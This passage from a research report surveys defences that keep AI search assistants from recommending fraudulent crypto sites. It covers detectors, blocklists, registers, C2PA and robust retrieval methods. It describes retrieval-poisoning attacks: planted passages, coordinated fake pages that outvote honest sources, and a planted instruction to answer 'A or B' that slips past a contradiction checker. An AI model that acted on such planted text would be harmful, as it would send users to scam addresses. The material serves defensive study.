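| Step 1 alone | 17 | – | – |
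| With PhishLLM | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| With HtmlLLM | 36 | 67 | 13 |
| With XGBoost | 46 | 83 | 83 |

XGBoost's perfect score on the answers is misleading because it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless links. HtmlLLM was the best compromise, though it wrongly flagged 10.7% of the harmless links. PhishLLM did badly partly because it looks for phishing sites, and about half of the malicious sites were of other kinds. The defence corrected fewer answers with PhishLLM than with no detector. The difference could be chance, since there were only 46 answers, but a detector that wrongly marks a link as safe might also make the model less likely to treat that link as unsafe.

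When a detector made a mistake, GPT-4.1 sometimes still picked the right official site from memory, especially for software downloads and cryptocurrency, but memory can't help with a wallet too new to be in the model's training data.

A slower check can find more evidence. ReDence, the detector that Kaur and colleagues used in their blocklist test, explores a site for up to two minutes. It clicks buttons, fills in forms with invented details and searches for the company elsewhere. On a page offering a free backpack, it found that the countdown restarted and that visitors couldn't click on the supposed winners' names. It then followed the offer to a page that asked for a credit card.

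In a laboratory test, ReDence missed 31 of 1,551 scam sites and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 legitimate ones. In a similar task, two experienced reviewers, given two minutes per site, together correctly identified 37 of 60 scams. ReDence took a median of 44 seconds per site, which is slow for checking every link in an ordinary answer but reasonable before a large payment.

New businesses are again at a disadvantage. An earlier, larger model that Kaur and colleagues used to train ReDence flagged 34 of 1,200 legitimate sites as fraudulent. It sometimes treated a new domain, a sparse website and a lack of reviews as signs of fraud. It also classified some scams as legitimate because it had not found enough evidence against them.

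### What a warning is worth when fraud is rare

In the detector test by Luo and colleagues, 41% of the links were malicious. Real answers contain far fewer malicious links, so a warning about one is much less likely to be right.

Suppose an assistant collects 1,000 links, of which 20 are malicious. A checker catches 95% of the malicious links and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 19 malicious links and about 10 harmless ones, so about 19 of its 29 warnings are right. In general:

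share of warnings that are right = c × p / [c × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of links that are malicious, c is the share of malicious links that the checker catches, and f is the share of harmless links that it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to this imaginary checker and to the measured ones. The last column sets p to 0.28%, the share of links that Netcraft found to be malicious in its 2026 test of live assistants.

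| Checker | c | f | Warnings that are right, if 2% of links are malicious | Warnings that are right, if 0.28% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker | 95% | 1% | 66% | 21% |
| ReDence, laboratory test | 98% | 3.1% | 39% | 8% |
| HtmlLLM | 81% | 10.7% | 13% | 2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 69% | 3% | 0.4% |

The answers in Netcraft's test contained about seven links each. If HtmlLLM's errors were independent, more than half of such answers would include at least one false warning, even if none of their links were malicious.

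A weak warning can still justify caution when a mistake would be expensive. With $2,000 at stake against a benefit of $20, as in the earlier add-on example, even a 2% chance of fraud is reason enough to hold back a payment. For an ordinary question, the assistant could use a different source instead of showing a warning. The user loses little if other good sources exist, but this could hide an honest new wallet completely.

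The error rates also depend on which sites the checker examines. At its laboratory rate, ReDence would have wrongly flagged about 17,000 legitimate sites during the October test, but the researchers counted only 12. This is probably partly because the legitimate sites in the laboratory were businesses similar to the scams, while many newly certified sites sell nothing and are easier to clear. The manual checks may also have been too lenient, since the reviewers saw only sites that ReDence had already flagged.

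ReDence also missed scams in the field. The researchers checked 2,000 of the sites it had cleared and found one scam. At that rate, it would have missed roughly 270 in total, but an estimate based on one case is very uncertain.

### Registers that tie a name to an address

A blocklist can include only frauds that somebody has already found, but a register of genuine addresses can expose an impostor site on its first day. If a page claims to be a wallet's official site but its address differs from the one in the register, that is strong evidence of fraud. If the register has no entry for the wallet, it provides no evidence either way, and the assistant should describe the wallet as unverified.

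Several kinds of register already exist, and their admission rules differ a great deal.

| Register | Who admits entries | What happens to an honest newcomer | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of official domains | Whoever compiles the list | Stays unlisted until the compiler notices it | A fake of an unlisted company, or a mistaken entry |
| Restricted domains, such as .gov and .bank | The domain's operator, after checking eligibility | Can't join unless it is the right kind of organisation | Pages planted on a hacked site |
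| Financial regulator's register | The regulator | Has to apply and wait, if the rules cover it at all | A copy of an authorised firm's name and registration number |
| Token list | An exchange, wallet maker or data site | Can trade, but may carry a warning | A listed token whose creators later abandon it |
| Blockchain name, such as one ending in .eth | Software, for anyone who pays for an available name | Can join at once | A name that resembles a well-known one |

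Restricted domains work well for questions about a tax office or a participating bank but do little for most crypto projects, which don't qualify for them. They also don't rule out planted pages, such as ones on government sites that list fake phone numbers.

A regulator's register shows that a firm has permission to operate. Fraudsters sometimes pose as authorised firms, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority calls these impostors clone firms. An assistant therefore has to match the web address or phone number in the register as well as the name. Legitimate crypto wallets can also be missing from a register, because the European Union's rules for crypto companies, known as MiCA, cover businesses that hold customers' coins but not the makers of wallets whose users hold their own keys.

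A token list typically pairs each token's name and symbol, which anyone can copy, with its contract address and blockchain. Anyone can publish such a list, so its value depends on who maintains it and how they check new entries. A listing helps establish that a token is the one the user meant to buy, but it doesn't show that the token is a sound investment.

A blockchain name stands in for a long address and is easier to read. The record proves that whoever controls the name chose that address, but that person may have no connection with the company the name suggests. The record is more useful if the company also publishes the name on its official website, though the assistant must first find that website.

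CtPhishCapture provides some evidence that a carefully compiled list can work. Its researchers listed 176 legitimate wallets and their official websites by starting with a crypto data site, searching several app stores and checking the results by hand. For 97 of the wallets, they also recorded the Android app's digital signature. They classed another app as a fake if it had a similar name or icon but a different signature.

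They found 10,612 fake apps this way, only 21% of which had been reported before. A search for identical names would have missed the 28% that used a different name from the genuine app. For websites, the system gave GPT-4o the official logos and descriptions of well-known wallets. On two samples of 1,000 wallet-related pages, the system found 92% to 94% of the fakes without flagging any genuine pages.

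Those results cover only wallets on a list that specialists assembled by hand. If a fake imitated a wallet outside the list, there would be no genuine version to compare it with. Somebody also has to keep such a list current as companies move, merge or close, and a mistaken entry could be worse than no entry because the assistant would have good reason to trust it.

The best evidence with browsing agents comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who tested a domain check that reduced leaks for all seven models. They supplied the correct domains, so the test shows what an agent can do with a good register but doesn't cover how to build one.

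Identity checks can also become outdated after a source is admitted, as with the hacked and resold advertiser accounts that Security Alliance found. A register needs both an initial check and a way to remove an entry when control of the source changes.

### What a signature proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to photos, videos and other files. The program that creates or edits a file calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the protected parts of the file change. It puts the hash in a manifest, together with statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI, and signs the manifest with a private key. Other software can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the manifest or the protected parts of the file.

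A valid signature therefore connects those statements with a particular key but doesn't show that they are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also describes attacks in which someone replaces a manifest with one containing different statements. The new signature can be valid, so the reader has to check who signed the manifest as well as whether the signature is valid.

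A fraudster could sign a picture on a fake wallet site with their own key. The manifest might accurately record when they made the picture and with which program, while they use the text beside it to ask for a seed phrase. If the software shows the signature as a green tick, users might think somebody has checked the wallet.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises promoters of C2PA for sometimes overstating what it does. The standard is designed to reveal changes to the credentials but only some changes to the file, because it allows parts of the file to be left out of the check. Its designers did not intend it to determine whether content is authentic.

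Missing credentials are not evidence of fraud either. Camera makers have built C2PA into some models, starting with Leica's M11-P in October 2023, Adobe includes it in its creative software, and AI image generators attach it to their output. But C2PA is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the credentials. FreeDrain's lures used screenshots of real wallets, which would normally have lost any credentials the originals had.

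An invisible watermark can survive some of these changes and point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining the two and investigating when a file conflicts with its signed history.

C2PA could help an assistant most when the user already knows which organisation should have signed something, such as a company's video announcement. It helps less against the frauds described so far, which mostly rely on text, links and phone numbers. No one appears to have tested whether credentials change which sources a search assistant cites or endorses.

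### Ranking the four by evidence

| Rank | Defence | Field results | Laboratory results | Still a matter of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocklists and domain reputation | Low early coverage of 4,042 scams, and fewer complaints after Baidu removed fake wallets from its index | Little needed, given the field data | How quickly shared crypto lists stop new frauds |
| 2 | Link and page checks | ReDence found thousands of scams, outside any search assistant | Luo and colleagues' defence corrected 36 of 46 answers with its best-balanced detector | Use on every link in a live assistant |
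| 3 | Registers | A list of 176 wallets helped find fake sites and apps | Official domains reduced leaks by browsing agents | Token lists, regulators' registers and blockchain names as checks on an assistant's answers |
| 4 | C2PA | Adoption, but no measured effect on fraud | Attacks on the standard | Nearly all of its possible benefit to search assistants |

The ranking reflects how much evidence exists on each defence, not how well it works. Blocklists come first because researchers have measured their failures thoroughly. Registers may be more useful for questions about an official address, since they don't depend on a victim reporting the fake first.

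## Weighing sources by reliability and independence, 2024–2026

An assistant will sometimes retrieve a page that no blocklist or register mentions and have no way to tell whether it is genuine. It can still read the page but limit its influence on the answer, depending on how reliable the source seems and whether it is independent of the others. Discarding every such page would hide honest newcomers.

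### Giving each passage one vote

When a model reads all the retrieved passages together, one planted passage can change how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, and a program then combines the answers.

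The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose an assistant retrieves ten passages about a wallet's official address, and an attacker controls m of them. The other 10 − m passages are honest, though some may be wrong or may not mention the address. The attacker can't change the result if:

honest votes for the leading answer − honest votes for the runner-up > m

This holds whatever the planted passages say, because they can add at most m votes to the runner-up. The table shows some invented cases.

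| Planted passages | Honest votes for the right address | Honest votes for a wrong address | Honest passages with no answer | Is the right answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Yes, the lead of 5 is more than 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes, the lead of 4 is more than 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | No, the attacker can force a tie |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | No, the attacker wins by 3 votes to 1 |
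| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No, the attacker can force a tie |

Open-ended answers are harder to count because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. In the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers, but never has to appear in more than three. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two. If only five do, one is enough, so a single planted passage can get a fake address onto the keyword list, although the model may still choose another address.

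With one of the ten passages corrupted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to about 70% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, whatever the attacker wrote. In tests with two actual attacks, the defence kept the success rate to at most 15%, compared with up to 97% on the short-answer questions without it. The guarantee disappeared when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

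Combining keywords also loses information. Even without an attack, one model's score on writing short biographies fell from 78 to 65 out of 100. The method wasn't designed for questions whose answers depend on facts from several pages.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers to choose which documents the model should read together. Their method works as follows:

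1. The model answers the question from each document alone. Documents with no relevant information drop out.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. A program finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the highest-ranked documents.
4. The model writes the final answer from the documents in that set.

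In graph theory, the set in step 3 is called a maximum independent set. "Independent" here means only that no two documents in the set contradict each other, so three pages by the same fraudster can count as independent.

Suppose the first, second and fourth search results give a wallet's real address, while the third and fifth give a fake one. The method keeps the three pages with the real address. If the fraudster adds a third fake page in sixth place, the two sets are tied, and the method still keeps the real address because the top result gives it. If the fraudster adds a fourth, the fake pages become the largest set, and the method keeps those instead.

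The method is guaranteed to keep exactly the honest documents if the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents. If the checker makes limited mistakes and the attacker controls at most a fifth, the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. This second guarantee is of little use for a list of only ten, so Shen and colleagues also ran simulations. Even when the checker missed 20% to 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted documents, planted ones rarely got through until there were about three among the ten.

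The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini answered 100 news questions correctly when the researchers replaced one of ten documents with false text.

| Method | No attack | False text ranked first | False text ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The differences between the two defences under attack are small for a test of 100 questions. ReliabilityRAG had a clearer advantage on biographies because it still let the model read whole documents. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 on biographies and RobustRAG scored 61.

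For longer lists, the method repeatedly samples a few documents, favouring those near the top, and compares the resulting answers. In a test with 50 documents, one containing planted instructions reached the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first and 0.8% when it ranked last. The protection therefore depends on the top positions being hard for attackers to reach, and they may not be, since user-generated pages appeared at the top of Luo and Chen's product searches.

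The ranking in these tests was also an imperfect measure of reliability. Shen and colleagues took results from Google, then reordered them with a program that scores how relevant each text is to the question. A fraudster can write text that scores well on relevance, as in the PoisonedRAG attack.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the contradiction check. The checker rarely flags a conflict between "A" and "A or B", so they wrote the planted document to instruct the model to give both the right answer and the wrong one. When ranked first, this document reached the final selection for 72% of questions, up from 61%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose the right answer anyway. This result is less reassuring for wallet addresses, where an answer listing both the real address and the fake one could still send some users to the fake.

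A later graph method, *RADAR* (2026), also selects reliable single-document answers before the model writes the final one. Under its prompt, the model may not correct or question the selected answers. This stops the model from adding unsupported claims, but also from rejecting a planted answer that has passed the selection.

### Where credibility labels come from

Other methods give each source a credibility score or label. Shen and colleagues describe two, CrAM and RA-RAG. CrAM takes scores from an outside credibility estimator and reduces the attention the model pays to low-scoring passages. RA-RAG estimates the reliability of sources in advance and gives reliable ones more weight in a vote, but Shen and colleagues note that nobody had shown it to withstand attacks. Credibility-aware generation trains a model on passages with labels such as "high" or "low" credibility, so that it learns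 how much to rely on each.

All of these depend on someone supplying good labels. People can label sites by hand, as TrustRank's designers did for their seed sites, but honest new sites then start without a label. Domain age and search rank are easier to collect, but fraudsters can buy or manipulate both. Luo and Chen's simple version, which ordered pages by who could write them, helped only modestly.

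A program can also estimate reliability without labels. It can start by treating all sources equally, see how often each agrees with the majority, give more weight to those that agree more often, and repeat. This works if most sources are honest and reach their answers independently. A fraudster's accounts could gain weight by agreeing with one another, or by publishing accurate articles for months before publishing a false one.

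### When the attacker has the majority

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both assume that the attacker controls a minority of what the assistant retrieves. Xiang and colleagues write that unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, even a person relying on the retrieved passages couldn't find the right answer.

An attacker may control a tiny share of the web and still have a majority in one set of results. Li, Guo and Xu tested this in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026), using general-knowledge questions and a system that gave the model five passages. For each question, they planted three passages that made the same false claim in different words. At least one reached the top five for 94% of questions, and all three did for 53%.

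With either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG, the attack succeeded for 51% of the questions where at least one planted passage got through, compared with 58% without a defence. Either defence also lowered accuracy without an attack from 33% to 22%. The researchers used simplified versions of both methods, which gave identical results on these short answers, so the test doesn't cover everything the full methods can do.

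The two defences did much better against one planted passage than against two or three. One passage succeeded 23% of the time, two succeeded 52% of the time, and three succeeded 59% of the time. Two planted passages out of five, though a minority, can still form the largest group if the other three don't all contain the right answer.

The researchers had made retrieval fairly easy by adding the planted passages directly to a list of 50 candidates. When the passages had to compete with the whole database for a place on that list, all three reached the top five for only 20% of questions. Without a defence, attacks that got at least one passage through still succeeded 51% of the time.

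A data void creates the same problem with fewer planted pages. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 19% to 31% of the documents contained the correct answer, depending on the question set. That is two or three in ten, so three planted documents could match or outnumber them. For their tests with several planted documents, the researchers replaced the unhelpful documents with reworded copies of helpful ones, which made an honest majority much more likely. There may be no honest pages about a newly launched token, and then no voting rule can recover the truth.

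### What three agreeing sources are worth

Synthetic consensus works because people and programs tend to count sources that agree without asking whether they are independent. Bayes' rule shows how large the error can be. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain wallet is safe, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then finds three favourable reviews. Each would be three times as likely to appear if the wallet were safe as if it were not, so each independent review multiplies the odds by 3:

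(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance that the wallet is safe. If one party wrote all three reviews, the second and third add nothing, and the calculation is:

(1/9) × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 mean only a 25% chance. Even that is too high if the author is a fraudster who would have published a favourable review regardless, because such a review is no evidence and the chance stays at 10%.

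An assistant will rarely know for certain who wrote the reviews. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that one party wrote all three. Suppose also that a favourable review appears 60% of the time for a safe wallet and 20% of the time for an unsafe one, which gives the same ratio of 3. The probability of seeing all three reviews is then:

- **If the wallet is safe:** 0.8 × 0.6³ + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.293
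- **If it is unsafe:** 0.8 × 0.2³ + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.046

Together, the reviews multiply the odds that the wallet is safe by about 6.3 instead of 27, which puts the probability at 41%. A modest suspicion that one party controls all three reviews removes much of the value of their agreement, because three separate authors would rarely all praise an unsafe wallet, but one author can easily do it three times.

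Asking several models doesn't replace checking independent sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) polled three models from different companies and found that their errors weren't independent, because all three had read the same retrieved text.

Assistants also count dependent sources as separate when no fraud is involved. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33%), the citations seemed to give several sources for a claim but didn't trace back to at least two separate origins.

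To train models to avoid this, the researchers built a small reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. It checks whether the cited sources are independent and whether the answer notices conflicts between sources. When sources conflict, it also checks whether the answer considers their authority and how recent they are. The researchers wrote examples with known faults to train and test it. Other AI models and human experts checked the test examples, and the reward model labelled 84% of them correctly.

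They then used its scores to train a model that wrote answers from fixed sets of documents. The share of answers that passed the independence check rose from 31% to 62%, as judged by a different model. This is the most direct evidence that training can improve how a model handles dependent sources. The experiment didn't test fraud, though, and the judging model was given only each document's text and details such as its address, date and authority rating. It could recognise copies of one press release but would probably miss three pages written separately by one fraudster.

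### Grouping linked pages before the model answers

An assistant could group pages that seem to share an author or origin and count each group as one source. Tang and colleagues suggest doing this by merging copies on different sites and articles with near-duplicate titles. Chen and colleagues also call for independence checks. Neither team tested the idea.

Checking for duplicate titles would catch only part of a paid network. Tang and colleagues found that 14% of the placements whose titles they compared had a near-identical title on another account. The accounts' posting patterns reveal more, but an assistant rarely has access to them.

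Li and colleagues tested a method that needs only the retrieved text. Their program, CoordGuard, measures how close each passage is in meaning to the question and to the other passages. It then scores every pair:

pair score = similarity of the two passages × relevance of the less relevant one

The program links pairs whose scores stand out from the rest to form groups. It ranks the groups by similarity, relevance and size, and removes the top one. Planted passages tend to score highly because they must match the question to be retrieved and make the same claim as each other to be effective.

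Removing the top group every time lowered the attack success rate from 58% to 17%, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 33% to 19%. A more cautious version, which removed only groups with unusually high scores, kept accuracy at 32% but let 33% of attacks succeed. Filters for near-duplicate text barely helped. The models that wrote the answers were small (at most about 9 billion parameters), so these rates may not apply to the strongest current assistants.

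Unlike voting, this approach treats close agreement as a warning instead of support. SeCon-RAG splits the passages into two groups and keeps the more consistent one. In the same tests, it let 41% of attacks succeed, because the more consistent group was often the attacker's.

The closest test of counting a group as one source had less encouraging results. Li and colleagues tried variants that kept one central passage from the group or refilled the empty places from the original search ranking, and 45% to 49% of attacks succeeded. In a separate test without a defence, one planted passage succeeded almost as often as three (48% against 58%). Grouping corrects the count of sources, but the model may still rely on the one passage that remains.

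Removing the whole group doesn't necessarily produce the right answer either. Among questions where the attack had succeeded, 21% now got the correct answer and 61% got a different wrong one. Refilling the gaps with lower-ranked passages known to be clean raised the share of correct answers to 40%, but a real assistant wouldn't know which passages were clean.

### How fraudsters could adapt, and who else gets grouped

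Li and colleagues also tried to get past their own filter. Giving the planted passages different supporting arguments didn't help the attacker, because the passages still discussed the same subject and matched the question. Making them less similar in meaning raised the attack success rate to 29%. In another test, choosing passages that the filter scored lower raised the rate from 18% to 22%. The researchers didn't test an attacker who optimised the passages against the complete system.

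Planting fewer pages may be a simpler way around the filter, since a lone page has no others to form a group with. In a test that kept the honest passages the same, one planted passage succeeded 21% of the time with the filter on, compared with 7% for two and 8% for three. *RAGSentinel* (2026) criticises TrustRAG, another clustering defence, for a related weakness, which is that planted documents may not form one coherent cluster when several attacks target the same question at once. A fraudster might also imitate the genuine pages so closely that the filter groups and removes the genuine ones too, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

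Honest publishers can also look coordinated. Many newspapers may carry the same news agency report, and treating their copies as one source is reasonable unless some of them checked the facts themselves. Removing all the copies would lose accurate information. If only one copy is kept, a rule that favours well-known domains could deny the citation to the small publisher that did the original reporting. Account-level signals lead to similar mistakes. The rule that Tang and colleagues used to find coordinated accounts also matched 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content.

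In the CoordGuard tests, the filter did the most harm on questions with only one good source. In 80% of the cases where it made an answer worse without an attack, the only supporting passages came from one source and formed the group it removed. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of these cases, so better handling of copies wouldn't fix the problem.

When a user asks for a wallet's official web address, a filter could easily mistake the maker's own pages for a coordinated campaign, because its home page, help pages and documentation use similar words and match the question closely. These pages aren't independent of one another and don't need to be, because the maker is the right authority on its own address. An assistant could keep them if a register confirmed that the maker controls the site. If a new wallet isn't in any register, the text alone may not show whether the pages belong to the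 maker or to an impostor.
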